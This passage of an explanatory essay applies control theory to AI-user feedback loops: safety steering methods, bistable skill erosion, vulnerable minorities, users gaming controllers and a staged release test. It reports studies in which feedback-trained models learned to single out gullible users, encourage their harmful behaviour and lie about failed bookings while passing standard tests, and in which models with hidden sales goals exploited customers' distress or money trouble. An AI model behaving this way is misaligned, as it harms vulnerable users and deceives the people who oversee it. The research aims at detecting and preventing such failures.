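| Llama 2, 7 billion | 6.1 → 1.3 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 | 41.6 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 23.9 → 0.7 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 | 27.6 → 29.4 |

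The three larger models lost little, but the smallest lost almost half its mathematics score. Tran and colleagues say that usefulness was preserved, which is hard to accept for the smallest model. The strength of the steering is probably not the cause, because the score was still 13 when they reduced α tenfold, and three other steering methods produced scores between 12 and 14.

When the researchers raised the strength, α, from 0.01 to 1 on the same model, the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 29 to 77 per cent, and its MMLU score fell from 56 to 38.

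The near-zero figures also depend on the prompts. When attackers adapted to the defence, the harmful share was still 53 per cent on Gemma, with large variation between runs, and about 2 to 25 per cent on the other three models. All four models are small and old by current standards, and Tran and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

Developers can train a separate limit for each category of risk and combine them. The combined limit uses a smooth approximation to the smallest of the distances to the individual limits, so satisfying it satisfies all of them. In a test with 14 categories, Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 22.8 per cent of prompts without steering, an average of 4.7 per cent with one category's limit, and 0.9 per cent with all 14.

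Under a simplified description of how hidden states change from one token to the next, BarrierSteer's theorem guarantees that a hidden state on the safe side of the learned b stays there and that one on the unsafe side moves back. Whether the text is safe depends on how well the network learned to tell safe from unsafe. Its training labels apply to whole responses, so a harmless opening word counts as unsafe if the rest of the response was harmful. A reply that flatters a deluded user could easily pass as safe if the labelled data contained nothing like it.

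### Keeping a fixed clearance

A barrier rule lets the system come arbitrarily close to the limit without crossing it. At a distance of 0.03, a small classifier error could mean the text is already past the limit. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimum clearance with a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that becomes infinite before the system reaches the limit.

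In their example, the required clearance is 0.1 and the penalty at distance h is log(h/(h − 0.1)). The penalty is 0.41 at a distance of 0.3, 1.10 at 0.15 and 2.40 at 0.11, and it grows without limit as the distance approaches 0.1. The designer also chooses a comfortable distance, in this case 0.3. Whenever the system is closer than that, the filter must make the penalty fall towards 0.41 at an exponential rate. This keeps the penalty finite, so the distance never reaches 0.1. Singh and colleagues prove more precisely that the distance never drops below 0.3 or its starting value, whichever is smaller.

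The proof assumes that the classifier is smooth and that the correction can always influence the classifier's score, be as strong as necessary and update continuously. It also assumes that the system does not start out moving toward the limit too fast.

In 150 simulated runs of a toy model with two tokens, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with an ordinary barrier. No run crossed the limit, but two of the 150 runs with the new filter came closer than the required 0.1, even without any disturbance. This is probably because the simulation updated the correction at intervals, whereas the theorem assumes continuous updates. Real language models also compute in separate steps, so the gap between theorem and practice is likely to be wider there.

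The extra clearance required about 56 times as much control effort. When the researchers added a moderate disturbance designed to do as much damage as possible, 18 per cent of runs crossed the limit with the new filter and 55 per cent with the old one. With a disturbance twice as large, the shares were 65 and 78 per cent. Because the toy model doesn't write text, Singh and colleagues could not measure lost usefulness, and they make no claims about deployed models.

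### Proportional, integral and derivative steering

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states to strengthen or weaken a trait, as in Kirk and colleagues' experiment on friendly chatbots. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's layers, the successive stages of computation for each token, as the rounds of a feedback loop. The error at each layer is the difference between the average hidden state for text with the desired quality and the average for text without it.

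Nguyen and colleagues show that common steering methods are proportional controllers, which correct each layer in proportion to its error and leave some error behind. The researchers add an integral term, which sums the errors from earlier layers, and a derivative term, which responds to the change in error from one layer to the next. In a test on an untrained 150-layer model, the error levelled off above zero with proportional steering alone, overshot zero with the integral term added, and settled near zero with much less overshoot with all three terms.

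Two conditions guarantee stability. Let M be the largest factor by which a layer multiplies a small change in the average error, q the largest share of the error that can remain after a layer with proportional correction, and h the strength of the integral term. Proportional steering is stable if q is below 1. Adding the integral term keeps it stable if

q + Mh < 1

Suppose M = 1.5 and the proportional term removes 60 per cent of the error before each layer. Then q = 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and h must be below about 0.27. If the condition holds, some derivative correction is also safe. The integral term removes only the part of a disturbance that steering can reach through the layers, so some error can remain.

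On 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the full method reduced toxicity about eightfold in both models tested:

| Measure | Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs without steering | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| With proportional steering alone | 0.68% | 1.21% |
| With all three terms | 0.51% | 0.72% |
| MMLU, without steering → with all three | 53.1 → 51.3 | 65.3 → 64.5 |

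Proportional steering alone achieved most of this. The other two terms prevented about two more toxic outputs per thousand in Gemma and five in Llama, differences roughly as large as the variation between runs. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 9 per cent in Gemma and 6 per cent in Llama.

The controller uses errors averaged over training prompts, so the feedback operates only while the researchers are calculating the vectors. The finished vectors don't respond to what a particular user writes. The stability conditions apply to the average error, which may be a poor estimate of the error in an unusual conversation.

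Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a rule that measures the current hidden state. A linear sensor reads a trait such as negativity, and the rule acts only if the reading leaves an allowed band. If the band's upper limit is 0.6, the rule responds to a reading of 0.9 with the smallest change to the hidden state that brings the reading down to 0.6, and it does nothing at 0.5. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the rule reduced negativity and kept the text about as natural as before. The result depends on the sensor's accuracy, because the rule corrects the reading even when it is wrong.

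### From a score to a person

Steering closes feedback loops inside the model, across its layers and tokens. None of the theorems about steering cover the loop that runs through the user. As with drift, a model can therefore stay within its limits at every token while a person's false belief grows.

The filter proposed by Bajcsy and Fisac includes the user, but it guarantees only that the AI avoids states in which, by its own assessment, someone may have been harmed. If a chatbot makes a hurtful remark and the user hides the hurt, the AI may never register a failure. The AI also can't guess some needs. A cooking assistant can learn from general knowledge that metal doesn't belong in a microwave, but the user has to tell it about an allergy.

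A designer could try to put the barrier on the person instead. Suppose a chatbot regularly asks how confident a user is in a false theory, and the limit is 80 per cent. A user at 50 per cent has a distance of 0.3, so with α = 0.2 their confidence may rise to at most 56 per cent by the next measurement. To enforce this, the chatbot's replies would have to offset anything else that strengthened the belief, such as a persuasive friend or a video, and a chatbot with that much control over what people believe would itself be dangerous. Singh and colleagues need the same kind of control over a classifier's score, and their guarantee lapses wherever the correction doesn't affect that score.

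## Where linear reasoning fails, how the failure shows, and what to test

Most of the calculations so far assume that a loop is linear and doesn't change, so that doubling the deviation doubles the response for every user and every week. People break this assumption in at least six ways, and each can let an unsafe system pass a test that looks sensible.

### Two stable states

Suppose x is the share of their writing that someone hands to an AI assistant. People who write less get worse at it, so beyond some point delegation leads to more delegation. A simple equation with this property is

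next x = x + x(x − 0.3)(1 − x)

The loop has equilibria at 0, 0.3 and 1. Near zero its gain is 0.7, so small deviations fade, and a designer who measured the gain there would report a comfortable margin of 1.43. But while someone who starts at 0.25 is below 0.05 after 13 weeks, someone who starts at 0.35 is above 0.95 after 14. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium form its region of attraction. Here the border between the regions for 0 and 1 is at 0.3, and a designer can't find it from the gain near zero.

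The same equation shows hysteresis. Suppose a promotion adds 0.03 to x every week. If it ends after 19 weeks, the person drifts back to zero, but one more week is enough that they eventually hand over everything. A steady push of 0.02 a week is enough to remove the low equilibrium, but removing the high one takes a push of more than 0.08 a week in the opposite direction.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) shows that skill erosion alone can produce this pattern in a whole population. As more people use AI, more of the non-users are people who recently stopped using it and haven't regained their skills, so working without AI looks worse. In a related model, from *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), abilities that have fallen below a threshold don't recover when the AI is withdrawn and have to be rebuilt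 through protected practice or retraining. Nobody has measured these thresholds in real workers, but the one-way shift on X and beliefs above the splitting threshold in the chatbot model may be examples of the same effect.

*Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025) describes three ways a system can tip from one state to another: conditions change until the old state disappears, random noise pushes the system across the boundary between states, or conditions change too fast for the system to follow. A gradual change usually gives some warning, but a single large shock gives none. In the writing example, the gain at the low equilibrium rises from 0.7 towards 1 as the steady push approaches its limit, so people take longer to recover from small disturbances.

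The direct test is to raise the influence slowly, lower it again and compare the two paths, as *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) did this with populations of AI agents by adding "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion. Each population kept its opinion until the stubborn opposition reached a critical size, then flipped abruptly. The gap between the two paths measured how strongly the population's past kept its opinion from changing.

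Large sweeps belong in simulation, because running them on people would mean deliberately pushing some of them over the border. With real users, the safest repair is a cap set well short of where the border might be. Someone already past it needs a correction strong enough to bring them back, and a weak one can run for years without succeeding.

### A gain that changes

Suppose a user's gain is 0.8 on an ordinary day and 1.3 on a bad one, and one day in ten is bad. The geometric mean of the gains is 0.84 a day, so deviations fade over a long period. But if ten bad days come in a row, perhaps after a bereavement, a deviation first grows nearly fourteenfold. In a system with two stable states, that could push the user across the boundary between them, and later ordinary days wouldn't bring the user back.

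Novelty can also wear off, as the extra appeal of friendly chatbots did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The mix of users can change too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from new models, different users, or users becoming more willing to confide. Any of these could erase a stability margin measured a year earlier.

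A loop can become unstable by switching between settings that are each stable. Suppose a chatbot has two personalities, and under either one, a user's anxiety and late-night use both halve every round. The first personality also adds 2 units of anxiety for each unit of use, and the second adds 2 units of use for each unit of anxiety. Under either personality alone, both anxiety and use eventually die away. But if the software alternates every round, starting with the first personality, a user who begins with 1 unit of use and no anxiety has 4.25 units of use after two rounds, and use keeps growing. Keeping each personality for five rounds makes the loop stable again.

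Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, prove a general version of this for AI agents that adjust their own settings. The loop is stable if the average time between switches is more than

ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

Here γ is how fast deviations shrink within one setting, ν is the most that a switch can increase the measure of deviation, and Lρ is the part of γ that the agent's continuous adaptation uses up. In their simulation without adaptation, the formula required 1.30 seconds between switches, and the loop became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. If adaptation used up half of γ, the required time would double. Delays use up the same margin. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that these quantities may be hard to establish for systems built on language models.

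This failure shows when estimates of the gain for the same people differ by more than their error ranges. A designer can test for it by repeating the same small perturbation at different hours, after long sessions, and months apart. The designer should then choose a correction that suits the worst conditions found, and set a date after which each measured margin is no longer valid.

### The 2 per cent

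Suppose 98 per cent of users have a loop gain of 0.5 and 2 per cent have a gain of 1.1. The mean is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1.1 = 0.51, which suggests that the gain could almost double before anything went wrong. If everyone starts with a deviation of 1, this happens:

| Round | Average over all users | Each of the 98% | Each of the 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.95 |
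| 20 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 6.73 |
| 42 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 54.8 |

The average improves for seven rounds, so the results of a short A/B test would have favored the launch. The average then worsens, but it takes 42 rounds to exceed its starting value. By then, each vulnerable user's deviation is 55 times what it was at the start.

Companies usually report averages. For instance, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that learns directly from user feedback on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, and reports that this raised time spent in the app by 0.299 per cent. That could mean that everybody watched slightly more, or that 2 per cent of users watched about 15 per cent more and the rest watched the same amount as before.

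A model trained on user feedback can also learn to identify vulnerable users on its own. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users and repeatedly retrained it to favour replies that got a thumbs-up. In one setting, it acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like drugs or violence. Most users rewarded sound advice, but "gameable" users, whose background implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in.

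Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still advising everyone else properly. Nobody had instructed it to look for vulnerable people; it learned to treat the two groups differently because doing so earned the highest score.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this. With 2 per cent of users gameable, the model scored no worse on them than before the training. Adding safety data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training mix. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings and backfired in others. With this filtering, an assistant that had learned to lie about failed flight bookings learned instead to talk users out of the trip.

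The users in this study were language models playing roles, and the trained models are now old. But real ratings contain a similar signal. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, judgements or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were still above average where users had adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had visibly acted against their own values, often because those users expressed regret. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe risks occurred in fewer than one in a thousand, so they would be easy to miss in an average.

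*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models exploit vulnerable people when a business gives them a reason to. It asked 15 models to advise customers of fictional companies. One airline customer, short of money, asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no further instructions, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. With hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher because money was tight.

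Each message from a vulnerable customer was paired with one that said the opposite, for example that money was no problem. The researchers measured how much more often models used the customer's disclosed situation as a sales argument when they had the hidden goal, then subtracted the increase for the paired message. Across nine open models, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for emotional distress and 10.4 for money trouble. For the newest Gemini model tested, it was 19.4 and 21.6 points. Of the 15 models, 12 targeted at least one of these two vulnerabilities. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the hidden goal, which suggests that developers can prevent such targeting.

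The study covers single replies to invented customers and measures what models write, not what people then do. Its matched pairs are still the best available test for this failure, because testers don't have to guess which users are vulnerable. Monitoring alone is less reliable. The best detectors Jiang and colleagues trained recognised exploitative sales pitches with 83 per cent accuracy, but they missed more of them when the customer was vulnerable.

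Designers should report outcomes for the worst-affected 1 per cent of users as well as the average, and keep raw user ratings from dominating the training reward.

### People who learn the controller

Unlike a room with a thermostat, people can learn how a feed or a safeguard works and change their behaviour in response. Suppose a proportional correction of 0.4 reduces a runaway gain of 1.2 to a safe 0.8. If users learn to hide half of the behaviour, for example by reading without clicking or by opening a second account, the correction responds only to the half it can measure, so its effective strength falls to 0.2 and the gain rises to 1. If they hide more than half, the runaway resumes, and the designer's dashboard shows less than half of the real deviation.

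*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) analyses this problem for software that detects AI-written text. The paper proves that a detector can't increase anyone's use of AI if disguising the text is impossible, or if the benefit of disguising it doesn't grow with how machine-like the text was to begin with. Outside those cases there is no such guarantee. For example, a student who would have mixed their own sentences with a chatbot's may find it easier to generate the whole essay and run it through a rewriting tool.

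Some users also attack the loop deliberately. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), users who can only rate a model's answers can spread false information to everyone else through its training, using just a small amount of malicious feedback.

Gaming often shows up as a cluster of users just below a threshold. If a limit applies at 60 minutes, many people may record 58 or 59. The designer can set the limit at 50 minutes for one random group and 70 for another, and see whether the cluster moves. But the cluster can move whether people stop or switch to another account, so the test also needs a measure that the controller doesn't use, such as a survey about sleep. A separate measure would also have revealed the problem with Google's reasoning penalty. A more lasting repair is to give people less reason to evade the control, for instance by letting them set the limit themselves.

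### Steady totals and unpredictable individuals

A platform could keep average late-night use exactly on target while the same few people stayed up every night. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) shows that integral correction, the standard way to remove lasting error, can cause this kind of problem.

They study a controller that sends everyone the same signal, such as a price, and measures only total use. Each person responds with some randomness. They want the loop to be uniquely ergodic, which implies that each person's long-run average share is predictable and doesn't depend on where the system started. Without this, nobody can promise a given user a fair share over time.

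In their example, the controller is meant to keep five of ten people using a resource. When the signal is well above 5, each of the first five people uses it 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 3 per cent. When the signal is well below 1, the figures are 2 and 98 per cent. The average total is five in both cases, so both meet the controller's target. In 2,000 simulated runs, proportional-integral control met the target on average, but how often one of the first five people used the resource depended entirely on the controller's starting state.

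This happens because an integral controller adds every error to a running total. When people choose between a few options, the errors come in fixed steps. If the steps are 0.5, a total that starts at 0 can reach 0.5 or 1, while one that starts at 0.2 can reach 0.7 or 1.2, so the two can never become equal. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that, under conditions that digital systems commonly meet, such a loop can't be uniquely ergodic. The theorem doesn't determine how large the differences between people will be. They are large in the example because two very different allocations both meet the target.

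The researchers fixed this by replacing the integral term with one that keeps 99 per cent of its running total each round, so old errors lose half their weight in 69 rounds. In the long run, people's shares no longer depended on the starting state, but the overall total settled slightly off target. For most platforms, that small error seems acceptable.

*Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) applies this idea to AI regulation under the name "equal impact". It shows that unique ergodicity is restored in some systems if, for some fixed number n, the system can get from any state to any other in exactly n steps. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles in the Presence of Non-linear Filters* (2021) extends the guarantees to nonlinear controllers, but only under conditions that the paper calls relatively strong.

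Because the total looks normal, the symptom appears only in individual records. The designer can run several copies of the same simulated population from different starting states and compare what each person gets. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) uses a similar "multiple-worlds" design to study how the earlier choices of language model populations shape them. On a live platform, the designer can more simply check whether a user's share this month still depends on their share in the first week, after adjusting for what the user wants.

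### Stable and harmful

Suppose a user's extra late-night use next week is 60 minutes plus half of this week's. The gain is 0.5, the margin is 2, and the loop settles at 120 minutes. If the user stops completely during a holiday, they are back at 112 minutes four weeks after returning. The loop passes every test of stability, and that stability is why use climbs back towards its old level after the user tries to stop.

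The sampling loop described by Pagan and colleagues, in which one group of users mostly left the platform, ends in a similar state. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which presents the same case study, says the biased result appears to be a locally stable equilibrium. It adds that no group was under-represented at the start, so the loop itself created the bias.

Measurements of gain, margin and recovery time will not reveal this failure, because they all look good. Detecting it requires an absolute measure of harm, chosen in advance, and a comparison with people who don't have the feature. To bring the user down to 30 minutes at the same gain, the designer has to cut the weekly push from 60 minutes to 15, for instance by turning off notifications at night.

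### Nonlinear tools and what they require

Control theory has tools for several of these failures, but they require more knowledge of the system than a linear estimate does.

| Tool | What it can prove or provide | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | A region from which the loop returns to an equilibrium | How people respond to large deviations as well as small ones |
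| Contraction | All starting points lead to the same outcome | An upper limit on the size of the gain in every state |
| Robust control | One correction that works for a range of gains | The whole range, including the worst case |
| Adaptive control | A correction that follows a changing gain | How fast the gain can change, from data varied enough to estimate it |

In the writing example, x² is a Lyapunov function for the equilibrium at 0. It falls every week for any x between 0 and 0.3, which proves that all shocks smaller than 0.3 fade. But the proof depends on how accurate the equation is. If the real border is at 0.2, the designer has certified a region that includes people who won't recover.

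A loop contracts if any two starting points get closer together every round. The writing loop doesn't, because its gain reaches 1.26 between the two stable states. A proportional correction of 0.27 brings the gain below 1 everywhere and leaves 0 as the only equilibrium, though a correction of 0.13 is enough to remove the high equilibrium. Contraction is a strict condition, but it rules out both bistability and dependence on the starting point. Fioravanti and colleagues also cite a theorem that requires contraction only on average over random events. The user with one bad day in ten would meet that condition, since their average gain of 0.84 is below 1.

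Robust control uses a range for the gain instead of a single estimate. If the gain is always between 0.6 and 1.3, subtracting a correction of 0.95 leaves it between −0.35 and 0.35, so at least 65 per cent of any deviation disappears each round, however the gain varies. This guarantee can fail for the people who most need it. If a crisis raises someone's gain to 2, the corrected gain is 1.05 and deviations grow by 5 per cent each round.

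Adaptive control could follow that person by re-estimating the gain and strengthening the correction. But a well-controlled loop produces little of the variation these estimates need, so the designer would have to keep making small deliberate changes. The designer would also have to limit how fast the correction adapts, because faster adaptation makes the loop less tolerant of switching and delay.

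Gaming weakens all four tools because people who learn how the controller works change their behavior, and the equations in the proof then no longer match it. None of the tools solves the last failure either, because a harmful equilibrium can be provably stable.

### A release test

A designer can turn the six failures into a sequence of checks before full release, each with a result that stops the launch:

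| Stage | Stop the launch if |
|---|---|
| 1. Simulated users | Deviations keep growing in any plausible group, or users who seem vulnerable get worse advice than their matched controls |
| 2. Deliberate perturbation | The upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the gain exceeds 0.8 in any group, or people don't recover after the change ends |
| 3. Staged rollout | The worst-affected 1 per cent do worse than the worst-affected 1 per cent without the feature, or the gain rises from one stage to the next |
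| 4. Holdouts | A harm chosen in advance exceeds its agreed limit, even if it is stable |
| 5. Alarms on the margin | The alarm misses a planted fault, or detects it too late for a rollback |
| 6. Rehearsed rollback | Restoring the old system takes too long, or users stay changed afterwards |

The limit of 0.8 is a judgement. At that gain, a constant push already has five times its immediate effect. The team also has to set up the holdout group, alarms and rollback before the rollout begins, although it completes those checks later.

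Testing should start in simulation because it can include large shocks, attempts to game the system and many starting states without hurting anyone. Its weakness is that simulated people may not behave like real ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests its user model by editing someone's history, for example from five-star ratings to one-star, and the predicted reactions change accordingly. It also runs the model in a loop for ten turns, but still describes it as a useful proxy for human behaviour, not an oracle. In *CoSimRec* (2026), a study of coordinated content in recommenders, the simulated users aren't calibrated to real ones, so the study relies mainly on what the recommender shows before anyone reacts. Any failure in simulation should stop a launch until somebody explains it, and passing should only allow tests with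 people to begin.

In the perturbation stage, adults who have agreed to take part get small, harmless changes at random, such as slightly more posts about a hobby. The changes should come in at least two sizes. If doubling the change doesn't roughly double the response, the gain depends on the size of the deviation, so the designer can't extrapolate to larger deviations.

A staged rollout has to be large enough to include the people at risk and long enough for harm to show. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a group of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none of them, while a group of 10,000 will have about 200. In the earlier example, the average didn't start to rise until after the seventh round, so a stage of five rounds would have shown only improvement. The team should re-estimate the gain at each stage, because a feature can have a stronger effect once people's friends also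 have it and retraining includes their data.

Holdouts are the only stage designed to catch a harmful equilibrium, so they should continue after the launch.

A more sensitive alarm detects problems sooner but gives more false alarms. Suppose a team monitors the gain in 50 groups every week. If the alarm sounds whenever an estimate is two standard errors above normal, it will sound by chance about once a week, and staff will soon ignore it. At three standard errors, there would be three or four false alarms a year, but real problems would take longer to detect. At a gain of 1.1, a deviation doubles in a little over seven rounds. If harm begins at twice the current level, the team has to detect the problem, decide what to do and complete the rollback within seven rounds. The team can check whether it is fast enough by planting a fault in a copy of the system and timing the response.

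The rollback rehearsal should involve a small group who have actually used the new version. OpenAI's reversal in April 2025 restored a version that was also too sycophantic, so the team needs to test the old version for the same fault before relying on it. The team also has to roll back stored memories and profiles and remove the affected data from the next round of training, or the fault may return. Then it should follow the users for several weeks. If they don't return to the level of the holdout group, the company needs a plan to help people recover before it gives the feature to anyone else. The plan could include protected practice for lost skills or a review of the accounts they now follow.
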